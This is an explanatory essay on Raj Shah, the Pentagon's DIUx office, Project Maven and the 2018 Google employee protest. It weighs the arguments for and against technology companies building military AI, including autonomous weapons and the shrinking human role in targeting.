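# Raj Shah on Project Maven and Silicon Valley's resistance to military AI

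## Shah's Pentagon unit, Project Maven and the 2018 protest at Google

Raj Shah is an American investor and Air Force pilot who ran the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), from 2016 to 2018. He believes technology companies should help the US military. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used artificial intelligence to identify objects in drone video. Google then decided not to renew the contract. Shah, who sat in on some of the project's meetings, later called the protesters a vocal minority. He and Christopher Kirchhoff, a former White House and Pentagon official who helped lead DIUx, wrote a book about the office, *Unit X* (2024).

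Shah traces his interest in the subject to his time as a pilot. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Silicon Valley and the Future of Warfare*, a podcast interview with both men, he recalled flying an F-16 over Iraq in 2006, often near the Iranian border, with no moving map to show him where he was. A pilot in a rented Cessna could have had one that year, using a handheld computer and a hundred dollars' worth of software. Shah and others in the squadron loaded the software onto handhelds and flew with them. He later co-founded and ran Morta Security, a cybersecurity company that Palo Alto Networks bought in 2014, according to *Investor Spotlight* (2023), a profile from the Pentagon innovation network NSIN. He is now managing partner of Shield Capital, a venture firm founded in 2021. The firm invests in companies whose technologies suit both commercial and defense markets, according to *Raj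 Shah*, a biography from the think tank CNAS. He therefore has a financial interest in the military buying from such companies.

### DIUx and its faster contracts

Ashton Carter, then secretary of defense, announced DIUx in a lecture at Stanford in April 2015, and the office opened that August in Mountain View, across the fence from Google's campus. Carter had argued since 2001 that the military would come to depend on commercial technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Kirchhoff attributes the wide gap between military and commercial technology by 2015 to federal research spending, which went flat after the Cold War just as the consumer technology market grew rapidly, so the newest work moved into private companies.

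Those companies had little reason to sell to the Pentagon. Kirchhoff said companies usually waited 18 to 24 months for a contract under the federal acquisition rules, and bidders also had to build an accounting system that Pentagon auditors could use. Shah said the whole acquisition process took three to four years on average. A startup has to prove itself to investors about every 18 months to raise its next round of funding, so by either estimate it could run out of cash while it waited. Investors told young companies to avoid government work, and Shah received that advice at his own first startup.

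Carter put Shah, Kirchhoff and two other partners in charge of DIUx in 2016. They reported directly to him and could waive procurement regulations, according to a review of the book by Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (*"Hacking" the Pentagon to Unclog its Technological Arteries*). The method that made the office fast came from Lauren Daly, who already headed acquisition at DIUx. In Shah's telling, she approached him and Kirchhoff in their first week. She had found a clause, Section 815, in the latest National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy, and had written a twenty-page paper on how to use it. She and Kirchhoff flew to Washington the following week to meet the Pentagon's lawyers, and Carter eventually signed off.

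The clause concerned "other transaction" agreements, contracts that fall outside the ordinary acquisition rules. DIUx created a competition for awarding them, called the Commercial Solutions Opening. The unit posted a military problem on its website, and companies answered with five written pages or fifteen slides. Shortlisted bidders then pitched in person. The winner negotiated an agreement to build a prototype, and if the prototype worked, the military could give the same company a production contract without a new competition. The possibility of a production contract mattered most to startups, because a pilot project alone rarely covers its costs.

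Shah says the method let DIUx move in "sixty days, months, not years". The office later dropped "Experimental" from its name, and the Defense Innovation Unit's *2020 Annual Report* gives the average time from the close of bidding to a contract as 127 days in 2019 and 149 days in 2020, against a goal of 60 to 90. The unit blamed a growing number of projects and bids. These averages do not refute Shah, because they postdate his time there, and even 149 days is much shorter than the usual wait. But the contract paid only for a prototype, which took another 13 months on average, and by the end of 2020 about 43 percent of projects had led to at least one product that the military took further.

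The sums DIUx handled under Shah were small by Pentagon standards. In July 2017 he told the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, that DIUx had signed 37 pilot contracts worth $71 million in 14 months, according to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017). DIUx's showpiece was a software tool for an air operations center in Qatar, where airmen planned in-flight refueling by moving magnetic pucks around a whiteboard. Its coders delivered a working app in six months, while a large contractor was in the eighth year of a ten-year overhaul.

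### How Project Maven worked

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven outside Shah's unit on 26 April 2017. He did so with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He put the undersecretary for intelligence in charge and gave the team the narrow first task of helping analysts get through drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan directed the project, and Col. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, led it day to day.

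Drones were collecting far more video than people could watch, so most of it went unwatched. In an article on the project that December for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, security analyst Gregory Allen wrote that a team working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of what one drone's sensors recorded (Allen, 2017). Much of the work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the counts into a spreadsheet.

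To automate the counting, Maven's staff first needed labeled images. People marked what appeared in more than 150,000 stills from the video for the first training sets, with a target of a million images by the end of January 2018. The labels covered 38 classes of object, chosen with the fight against ISIS in mind. Engineers then trained neural networks on these images, a process that adjusts a network's internal settings until its predictions, poor at first, match the labels. The networks could then look for the same kinds of object in unlabeled video. This took specialized computing hardware that the Pentagon did not have, so the team built its own. The software then flagged objects in drone footage, and an analyst judged what the flags meant. Analysts reported errors during development, and the developers corrected the software in short cycles.

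Cukor hoped that one analyst would do two or three times as much work. In July 2017 he said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017. Writing within weeks of that deployment, Allen called the project's success "frankly incredible", but he mostly praised the speed of delivery, which was easier to judge at that point than accuracy. Later reporting is much less favorable. Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 history of the project, which Kraus (2026) summarizes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Special operators in Somalia, among the first users, thought the software was useless and disconnected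 it. More than half of its early detections were wrong. The software improved, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. By the end of 2018, Maven was in use at more than 60 sites.

People already disagreed about how directly this work contributed to killing. The 2017 software only flagged objects for a person to check, but that person was an intelligence analyst supporting a bombing campaign. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. Cukor's assurance accurately described the software he had but omitted his plans to use AI for targeting.

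### What Google and DIUx contributed

Google joined Project Maven as a subcontractor in 2017. The contract ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, and this arrangement kept Google's name out of public view, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). A Google spokesperson said that the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only."

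The evidence suggests that Google did more than that description implies, building detectors as well as helping others use TensorFlow, which anyone could already download. The Intercept reported that a team drawn from across the company was developing deep-learning technology for drone analysts, and Kraus writes that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

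The value of Google's contract is less clear. The first reports did not include it, and a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss contract details. Allen's figure of about $70 million is the cost of Maven as a whole, not Google's share.

DIUx had a supporting role in Maven. Work's memo does not list it among the offices that would run or oversee the project. Allen credits the unit with helping Maven's small team, none of whom were AI experts, win over leading people in the field. According to Pellerin's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*, written for the Pentagon's news service, DIUx was also one of three sponsors of an event in Maryland on 24 October 2017 at which Shanahan presented the project to more than 100 companies. Shah says only that he "would get to attend some of those Maven meetings", and none of these accounts credits him or DIUx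 with signing Google up.

Eric Schmidt linked Google and the Pentagon more directly. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, some of whose members advised on Maven, and until shortly before the news broke he was also executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### The protest, February to June 2018

Several senior engineers at Google objected to Maven in conversations with their managers before most of their colleagues had heard of it. In late February 2018 an employee wrote about the project on the company's internal social network without permission, and the news spread. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article that draws on interviews with 32 current and former employees, dates the start of the revolt to that post.

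The public learned of Google's involvement on 6 March, when the technology site Gizmodo published *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron). Google confirmed it the same day. At a company-wide meeting that month, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked how she could let management know that this was not acceptable. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, answered that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Executives held three further meetings on the ethics of AI, and the protest organizers made sure someone raised Maven every week.

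Employees had meanwhile been signing a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, published in The New York Times on 4 April, that it had more than 3,100 signatures, dozens of them from senior engineers. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the employees wrote. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and to announce that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

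Google began to make concessions within about a week. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. She said she was sorry Google had signed the contract without such rules. Unnamed attendees described her remarks to the news site Defense One, and Fortune relayed their account on 13 April.

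By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018), which also relied on Gizmodo's reporting. Their complaints included the ethics of the work and the company's secrecy. Outside Google, technology workers started a petition addressed to Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, and a group of researchers published an open letter.

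Published counts of the letter's signatures differ because employees could keep signing it. It had about 4,000 signatures when Google announced its decision in June, according to Best Practice AI, citing CNN, and Kowitt gives a final total of nearly 5,000. Google and Alphabet together employed more than 100,000 people a year later, so the signatories came to somewhat under one in twenty. The number who objected may have been higher, since some who agreed with the letter may not have wanted to sign it.

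In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It also published its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. According to Kraus, the pledge also covered surveillance. The principles did not bar military customers, and Pichai stressed that Google would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

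Most of the organizers counted the announcement as a win. Pichai played down their influence later that year, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to the people who were actually building AI. The timing supports the organizers' view, since Greene promised principles only after the letter had become public and conceded that the company had signed the contract without any.

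The protest had less effect on Maven itself. Google completed its contract, and the Pentagon's team kept using Google's algorithms while another company maintained them. In early 2020, Apple bought that company and ended the work.

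## Shah's account of the protest and his case for helping the US military

Shah gave his fullest known account of the Maven protest on 5 August 2024, on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The President's Inbox*. This was six years after Google's decision and four weeks after *Unit X* came out. The host, James Lindsay, had asked how much trouble the "flap" over Maven had caused DIUx.

Shah said the protest "caused some noise" in the short run, and that Google's withdrawal fed "the narrative in the Pentagon that you can't trust these folks." He recalled that anyone in the Maven team room could pick out the government staff by their short haircuts and tucked-in shirts. He said the engineers were "all Indian and Chinese immigrants and they loved it," while the protesters were "a vocal minority" who were "totally unrelated" to the project. He thought "that's all passed." In his view, Google,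 Microsoft and Amazon were by then very focused on government customers, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had taught people in Silicon Valley not to take democracy and borders for granted.

Shah is a good source on the Pentagon's distrust of Silicon Valley because he spent much of his time fighting it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that most of DIUx's battles were in the Pentagon and Congress, and that he took sixty overnight flights to Washington for them. Some opponents saw Silicon Valley as "a bunch of long-haired hippies" with no real interest in national defense. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven gave those opponents an example to cite.

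His evidence about the engineers is weaker. He met people who were working on Maven, and engineers with strong objections were less likely to be among them. He did not say which company they worked for, and Google was not the only contractor. "Totally unrelated" probably describes most of the thousands who signed the letter, but several senior engineers at Google had objected to their managers before the news spread through the company. The signatories also did not need to work on Maven to have a stake in it, since their letter was about what business Google should be in. If they were a minority, that may affect how much weight Google's managers had to give them, but not whether they were right.

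### Moral objections and business obstacles

Lindsay also asked how Silicon Valley had received DIUx. Shah mentioned the distrust that followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance, but said that "the issue wasn't philosophical, it was business." He said many people in the Valley were patriots, and many immigrants there wanted to support the country, but the government was too hard to do business with.

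A few weeks earlier, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Future Wars* panel in July 2024, Shah had described the disconnect differently, as "both philosophical as well as just sort of business related." He said that after Snowden, a lot of companies saw the NSA and the government in almost the same light as a foreign adversary.

The book he wrote with Kirchhoff is closer to what he said on the panel. In a passage that Gerstell quotes, they write that many engineers had "deep moral objections" to building anything that could help kill people, and pressed their companies to turn down military and intelligence contracts. Shah and Kirchhoff give this as a further reason for the split, after listing commercial obstacles.

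The two explanations fit different companies. DIUx dealt largely with startups, and a founder who might run out of cash while waiting for a contract had a business problem. Shah says interest rose sharply once companies saw that DIUx's competitions ended in real contracts. He remembered signing "dozens of contracts a quarter," but the figures he gave the Defense Innovation Board in July 2017 work out to about eight a quarter, so either the pace rose steeply afterward or he overestimated it. Google already had a contract and could easily afford to wait for payment. It gave up the work after employees objected on moral grounds, which faster procurement would not have addressed.

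Bilal (2025) thinks the book treats such objections with contempt. In his review, *Raj M. Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, Unit X*, he writes that the authors dismiss ethically concerned engineers as "hopelessly naïve," citing page 117. But he quotes only those two words, and elsewhere in the review he writes that the Pentagon's leaders saw the engineers as naive. The phrase may therefore describe the Pentagon's opinion rather than the authors', so the charge of contempt is best treated as Bilal's reading.

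Kirchhoff, speaking for himself, has said something quite different. "We celebrate transparency and dissent," he told Axios in July 2024, in *Saving a key bridge between Pentagon, Silicon Valley from the axe*. He added that the technologists closest to a technology should have a say in how people use it, especially in war, and said he had written this too. Shah also gives weight to the people closest to the technology, but he discounts the protesters because, in his account, they were not among them.

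According to Axios, the book also describes a 2017 field trial of Maven in Kandahar, Afghanistan. Marines used Gorgon Stare, a drone carrying 368 cameras that could capture 1.8 billion pixels a second, and a bank of 240 Nvidia chips processed the images. The Pentagon wanted software to do the first search because no team of analysts could watch everything a camera system of that size recorded.

### The case for helping

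Shah and Kirchhoff's case for closer ties does not depend on their opinion of the protesters. Assembled from the book and their interviews, it runs as follows:

1. Commercial companies now develop many of the technologies that matter in war faster than the military and its traditional contractors do.
2. Rival states, above all China, put their own commercial technology to military use.
3. A US military without such technology may lose a war or fail to deter one.
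4. A democracy depends on willing engineers and investors, because it does not order companies to serve the armed forces as China does.
5. American technology companies should therefore help the US military.

Kirchhoff has supplied most of the evidence for the commercial lead. He told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that when he and Shah took over DIUx in 2016, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were each worth more on the stock market than the entire US defense industry. On the podcast he compared the Pentagon's $280 billion of weapons spending with a consumer technology market of $25 trillion, about ninety times as large. These figures explain where investors put their money but don't show that any particular commercial product is better than its military counterpart. He compared products more directly in Conversations with Tyler's *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and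 the Future of War* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. The F-35 fighter's design was frozen in 2001 and the aircraft became operational only in 2016, he said, whereas Apple changes the iPhone's processor every year.

China is the main reason the two men give for urgency. Commonwealth Club World Affairs (2024), which hosted them that July, says they concluded that stronger ties between Washington and Silicon Valley are "an urgent necessity." Simon & Schuster's summary of *Unit X* (2024) refers to a Chinese order that all commercial firms make their research and technology available for military use. The policy behind the order is called civil-military fusion. Kirchhoff said on the podcast that under this policy, a startup with a useful product may suddenly find an officer of the People's Liberation Army on its board.

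Shah's example is DJI, the Chinese drone maker, which he told the July panel has perhaps 90 to 95 percent of the consumer market. In a hypothetical war, he said, the Chinese government could direct DJI's next drones to the army and have them fitted with facial recognition and munitions. His account of DJI's rise supports a narrower worry, that the United States could invent other technologies and then fail to produce them at scale. In that account, American companies built some of the earliest small drones, but by 2024 the country had virtually no commercial drone manufacturers left.

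According to Bilal, the book's introduction warns that the United States "might very well suffer an outright defeat" against China. Shah and Kirchhoff both use Ukraine to show what happens to a military that falls behind. Kirchhoff told the panel that Russian drones had destroyed about a quarter of the 31 Abrams tanks the United States gave Ukraine, and that the Ukrainians had pulled the rest back from the front. Shah mentioned two American guided weapons, the Excalibur artillery shell and a ground-launched bomb, that were no longer used in the fighting because they could not withstand electronic warfare. He had also visited a Ukrainian test range where a drone that failed against Russian jamming equipment would land and fly again that afternoon with new code.

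Ukraine is good evidence that a military needs to adapt quickly, but weaker evidence that it needs Google. Kirchhoff says that most of the drones at the front are Ukrainian, made by small companies in garage shops using open-source software. He also says that large American companies helped: Microsoft defended Ukraine's networks against Russian cyberattacks, and Amazon copied government records onto portable drives and took them to safety. Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons would not have ruled out either kind of work.

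Shah argues the fourth step with the most conviction. "We win by betting on the American way," he told the panel, meaning capitalism and the free movement of people and money. As evidence, he said on the podcast that all the leading large language models in 2024 were American, even though China had more people, more data and heavy state spending. When the panel's moderator, Carla Anne Robbins, objected that relying on "the kindness of strangers" was poor national security policy, Shah replied that "it's not kindness but it's incentives," since the US government is the largest buyer and can make helping worthwhile. He told the panel that the United States lacks an equivalent of civil-military fusion "for good reason," although Bilal reads the book as urging the country to copy it.

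The 2018 protest is awkward for Shah's argument because he attributes the American lead to leaving talented people free to choose their work. Some of them will choose not to work for the military, and the employees who resigned over Maven were using that freedom.

Shah's own investments are consistent with his argument. In Resilience Media's *From F-16s to Venture Capital* (December 2024), the interviewer asked him whether defense innovation was a patriotic effort or a business opportunity. Shah replied, "You can do well and do good at the same time." His firm, Shield Capital, had recently made its first profitable sale when Qualcomm bought Tetra, a company that optimizes chips for drones.

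The Ukrainian outlet Babel published an excerpt from the book on 19 June 2026, according to Ground News' *The Former F-16 Pilot and National Security Expert Pushed the Pentagon* (2026).

### Two further premises

The first four steps, if true, show that the US military would be stronger with the technology and that it needs willing suppliers. To conclude that companies have a duty, or even a good reason, to supply the military, Shah also needs to show that US use of the technology will be justified on the whole and that a company's refusal would do harm.

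Shah supports the claim about justified use by describing the world as a conflict between democracy and autocracy that innovation will decide. This gives a company a reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese or Russian one, but it does not show that the United States will use its weapons well in the smaller wars it fights more often. Kirchhoff himself cited the Gulf of Tonkin, the 1964 naval incident that drew the United States deeper into Vietnam, as an example of how easily a country can start a war "that should never have occurred." A person can also accept that American military power does more good than harm and still refuse to work on a particular project. Some of the employees who opposed Maven may have held that position, although they went further in their letter and rejected the business of war altogether.

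The claim that refusal does harm is harder to support from Shah's own account. If Google's withdrawal caused only "some noise" in the short run, it cannot have damaged national security much. Maven carried on, and another company maintained Google's algorithms. Shah could answer that a general refusal would do great harm even if a single one does little, and that Google's example made the Pentagon less willing to trust other technology companies. Both points are reasonable, and he saw the distrust himself.

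But he and Kirchhoff also blame the military's backwardness mostly on the military itself. Shah likes to quote Robert Work's remark that the Pentagon has "an innovation adoption problem" and not an innovation problem. In an Atlantic article that Robbins quoted at the panel, the two men wrote that the Pentagon had bought so little of what DIUx helped develop that it had almost nothing to send Ukraine. When Cowen asked whether law or culture kept the US military from modifying drones as quickly as the Ukrainians do, Kirchhoff answered that it was "completely cultural inertia." If the Pentagon doesn't buy useful products, one more company's reluctance to supply it matters less. That reluctance does the most harm when only a handful of companies can make the product, which may be true of the most advanced AI but isn't true of most of what DIUx bought.

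### The handheld map and the refueling app

Shah's favorite example is the commercial moving map that he and others in his squadron carried over Iraq in 2006. A pilot flying at about 500 miles an hour without one could stray into Iran and cause an international incident. Shah said on the podcast that this kind of improvising was common throughout the military.

The story is good evidence that commercial products had overtaken military ones in at least some functions, and that pilots knew this before procurement officials did. It has little bearing on whether a company should agree to military work. The pilots used a product already on sale to the public, so no company or engineer had to decide whether to build something for a war. The map also didn't change who made decisions about using force. It showed a pilot his own position, which he could check against his other instruments and the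 ground below.

The refueling app in Qatar is a better test, because DIUx commissioned it for a military operation. Gerstell describes the problem most fully. The air operations center controlled more than 1,500 military flights a day across 21 countries. Before anyone could move a puck on the whiteboard, airmen had to read figures aloud to colleagues whose computers could not communicate with theirs. The system could not keep up with changes in combat and weather, so for safety the center often had to launch a tanker to refuel a single aircraft.

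DIUx's coders worked out what the airmen needed and replaced the existing method with an app. It cost $1.3 million and saved enough on refueling to pay for itself in a week, according to a reader's summary of *Unit X* (2024) on Goodreads. The same reader says the rival Northrop Grumman program was $300 million over budget and three years late. That program was a wider overhaul, so the costs are not directly comparable. Even so, a small team that worked with its users had solved a problem that a large contractor had not.

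The app was closely connected to killing, because the tankers kept combat aircraft in the air for a bombing campaign in Iraq and Syria. Someone who thinks technology companies should stay out of war altogether has as much reason to object to the app as to Maven. The app's success therefore doesn't weaken that position, though it does weaken the idea that military software must be slow and expensive.

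Neither example settles whether the same methods suit AI that helps choose targets. A planner finds out the same day whether a refueling plan worked, because each aircraft either gets its fuel or doesn't. But when software labels a figure in a video as a fighter, there may be no reliable way to find out whether the label was right, even after a strike. A mistake in the app also mostly affects the aircrews who use it, while a targeting mistake affects whoever is on the ground. Maven made frequent errors early on, according to Lawfare, but its output went through human analysts before any use of force.

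Shah told the July panel that the military should separate software from hardware so that it can try different programs, because then "the cost of making a mistake is low" and it can always go back to the previous version. He is right about the refueling app, within limits, but he would be right about targeting software only during testing or while people reliably catch its errors, because restoring the previous version can't undo a death the software has already helped cause.

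### Kirchhoff on autonomous weapons

Kirchhoff has spoken more directly than Shah about weapons that select their own targets, and he has taken both sides of the debate over them. He has worked on special projects at the AI company Anthropic, according to Mal Warwick on Books, and earlier as an assistant to Eric Schmidt. In his interview with Cowen, recorded on 23 July 2024, he said that autonomous weapons "are here to stay" and that a country that decides not to pursue them is "going to lose." His main reason was that software is too difficult to inspect, so a country that stopped developing military AI could not know whether its rivals had stopped too. He said inspectors can check whether a country is giving up nuclear weapons, because making them takes specialized equipment, and can to some extent check chemical and biological weapons.

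He also cited the Cold War. In his reading of the research, nuclear weapons made war between great powers less likely, which suggests that rivals with matching technology can be safer than unequal ones. Cowen objected that rarer wars might also be far worse. The comparison is also imperfect because nuclear deterrence gave leaders at least some minutes to decide, while Kirchhoff expects future war to involve machines that react "infinitely faster than humans."

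The verification argument is the strongest support either man offers for the claim that refusal does harm, but it applies to countries rather than companies. A government that gave up military AI alone might well put its people at risk, but if one company declines a contract, the government can still hire another. The argument is also compatible with limits that a country adopts for its own reasons. Requiring a person to approve each attack, for example, can prevent mistakes whether or not an enemy does the same.

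Kirchhoff told Cowen that people should listen to the human rights community's arguments for banning such weapons, and that he donated part of his salary to Human Rights Watch while he was at the Pentagon. On the podcast, Lindsay asked him whether the United States might adopt commercial technology so successfully that it ended up with a way of fighting it could not control. Kirchhoff answered that it is "very much an open question" whether the military can use the new systems effectively and safely. He was most concerned about places where an enemy has cut off communications, so that people must decide beforehand how a machine will behave. The episode ended there, without an answer from Shah.

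Kirchhoff told Axios that people must remain in control, but he expects what control means to change. Rules that keep a "man in the loop," so that a person approves each use of force, may give way to "pre-delegation," in which commanders set conditions in advance and the machine acts when they are met. A person would still be responsible, but would have to predict the situations the machine might face rather than judge each one as it happens. An engineer deciding whether to help would have to trust those predictions as well as the government's intentions.

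## The objections to military AI work and to Shah's argument

### Responsibility for what the customer does

Diane Greene had assured Google employees that Maven's technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Those who signed the 2018 letter replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses. Google was building the technology for the military, they argued, and after delivery the military could easily use it to help with those same tasks. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full letter.

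Much of the letter concerns Google's own interests. The employees warned that the contract would damage the brand, make hiring harder and put Google in the same group as Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. They also rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part anyway, saying that Google's history, its motto "Don't be evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart.

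The argument about responsibility shows that engineers who can foresee how a customer will use their software share responsibility for the result, even when someone else gives the order. It doesn't show whether that result is good or bad. The employees called assisting military surveillance, with its potentially lethal outcomes, "not acceptable," without explaining what was wrong with the drone strikes themselves.

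The academics who supported the employees explained their objections in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* (2018), which was published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and drew more than 1,100 signatures. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a man who gave his job as senior imagery analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the sort of work that Maven was supposed to speed up. They objected to "signature strikes," in which the military attacks people because their behavior, seen from a distance, suggests that they are militants. Experts had questioned whether such strikes were legal, and the military had counted adult men as militants by default. The academics argued that more accurate image recognition would not solve these problems, because the military could still treat a man as a militant after the software had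 correctly detected him.

The academics had further objections specific to Google. It holds email, photographs and location data from people all over the world, and they feared it might combine this data with military surveillance, though they did not accuse it of having done so. They also thought that a company with users in so many countries should not ally itself with the armed forces of one.

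Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Dublin who resigned over Maven, objected to the surveillance as well as the killing. In an interview for the Internet Health Report (2022), she described a system meant to track every person in an area in near real time. She said there was talk of an interface that would let a user click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' interactions. She cited a 2012 report on a part of Pakistan where people under drone surveillance were afraid to send their children to school or attend funerals.

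Nolan credits the employee letter to Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group. Whittaker worried about the precedent. In remarks reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a research group she co-founded, she said that if Google could have done this work without internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line." She has since said that she began organizing because she kept winning arguments about ethics inside the company without changing anything, since Google's ultimate goals were profit and growth, and she saw collective refusal as a way to get the power that argument alone had not given her.

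A former national security official replied to the employees that spring in Just Security's *Google Employees' Ire Over DoD's AI Work Shows Need to Bridge Tech and Security* (2018). The official had worked for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which oversaw Maven, but not on the project itself. The official welcomed the letter as a departure from Silicon Valley's "amoral streak," but argued that intelligence work will continue with or without AI, and that people make mistakes in it. If AI can save civilians by reducing those mistakes, there may be an obligation to use it.

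This answer is better than saying that another company will do the work, because it gives a conscientious engineer a reason to take part. But it depends on the software reducing mistakes, which Maven's early versions did not reliably do. It also does not address the academics' complaint about signature strikes, because that complaint was about whom the military chose to target.

Kirsten Cukor, the wife of the Marine colonel who ran Maven, came to accept the project in a similar way. Katrina Manson, the project's historian, described Kirsten's reasoning in an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). Kirsten dislikes war but thinks anyone who wages it should do so ethically, and she believes her husband is ethical. She still half-joked to him that she might end up like the widow of the Winchester rifle family, who, according to legend, kept rebuilding her house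 because the rifle's victims haunted her.

### From labeling objects to choosing targets

The academics expected that commanders who came to see Maven's software as reliable would be tempted to reduce or remove human review of its labels. According to the news site Defense One, the Pentagon also planned to install image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones. The academics thought the Pentagon would then be "just a short step away" from drones that killed without human supervision.

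Manson's reporting largely supports them on the first point. She told Hendrix that the campaigners' concerns were "well-founded" because Maven's staff were trying from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps missiles, and did not make this public. Robert Work, who founded the project, told her he had always seen AI as a route to autonomy, by which he meant both software that finds targets and matches them with weapons, and machines that cross the front line ahead of soldiers. The Maven Smart System, the command software that grew out of the project, is essentially software of the first kind, although people still take part in the process.

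As a rough measure of how far the human role has shrunk, Manson also reports that in 2023 and 2024 the system's developers counted six points where a person took part in a decision that could lead to a strike. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. But US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which is looser than military leaders' frequent promise that there will always be a human in the loop.

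Putting Maven's own software on armed drones has taken longer than the academics expected. The Pentagon tried to adapt its algorithms to recognize Chinese ships, so that cheap attack drones could find them in a war over Taiwan. Ocean spray on a camera lens could make the software lose track of a ship, and the drone makers thought their own software was good enough. Manson says the effort did not go very well, but she also reports that some fully autonomous weapons already exist and that the United States is trying to develop more.

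Supporters of the Maven Smart System can reply that it may make strikes easier to investigate. The system tags each piece of data, so an investigator could trace what a commander knew, and headquarters can follow events at the front more closely. Manson accepts that this is possible. She adds that the public could not judge whether the military checks its targets properly unless the military disclosed how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it consults.

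A harder problem for the protesters is that their refusal did not prevent the slide they feared. When Google left, Cukor went to Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System. Shah could fairly say that the protest changed who did the work but little about the work itself. Nolan answers that no individual can stop a large corporation, but anyone can decline to contribute and speak about it publicly. That is a good reason to resign, though it gives less reason to expect that resigning will change how the military fights.

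### Wars that better equipment could not win

Responsible Statecraft's *Big tech isn't gonna solve our problems*, a review of *Unit X*, challenges Shah and Kirchhoff on what American technology is for. The reviewer agrees with them that military equipment often lags far behind civilian products and credits them with less faith in technology than Elon Musk or Peter Thiel. But Shah and Kirchhoff write that rival states came to doubt America's ability to "unquestionably win wars and keep the peace," and the reviewer asks when the United States last had that ability. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were mostly well trained and well armed. The reviewer thinks they failed because no level of technology could have achieved what their government sent them to do.

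This objection is strong against the idea that better technology would have won those wars, but weaker against buying the technology. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor's frustration began in Afghanistan, where he could not keep usable records of the roadside bombs that were killing and maiming Americans. Better software might have saved some of those people, even in a war the United States was going to lose. Besides, Shah and Kirchhoff worry mainly about a war with China, where equipment could matter more than it did against insurgents. The reviewer thinks planners see even China too much in military terms and neglect diplomacy. Shah and Kirchhoff could agree and still want better weapons in case diplomacy fails.

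The review also warns of catastrophic accidents caused by software failures. Manson describes a much simpler failure in Afghanistan in 2001, when a targeting device ran out of battery while US forces were calling in a strike. When it came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. The mistake didn't involve AI, but it shows how a machine can work as designed and still kill the wrong people because its users don't know what it does after a restart. Nolan, in *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, opposes autonomous weapons partly because all software has bugs. A person who reviews each attack has at least some chance of noticing a bug before it kills anyone.

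The reviewer also fears that leaders will go to war more readily when machines replace their own soldiers, and that pursuing military AI will start an all-out arms race. The first fear is plausible, but the review offers no evidence for it. Kirchhoff has a considered reply to the second. He told Cowen he had sat in White House meetings with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons. He respected Russell as a technologist but thought he argued without any sense of the research on what keeps rival powers from fighting. If the campaigners had managed to pause military AI, Kirchhoff said, "we would be even more imperiled in Ukraine today."

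His example only partly supports his argument. A pause that bound Ukraine but not Russia would have hurt Ukraine. But Russell's side wants a treaty that binds everyone, so the disagreement is again about whether anyone could verify one. Nolan doesn't think a treaty needs perfect compliance to be useful. She points out that there is a strong moral norm against using nuclear weapons even though several states have them.

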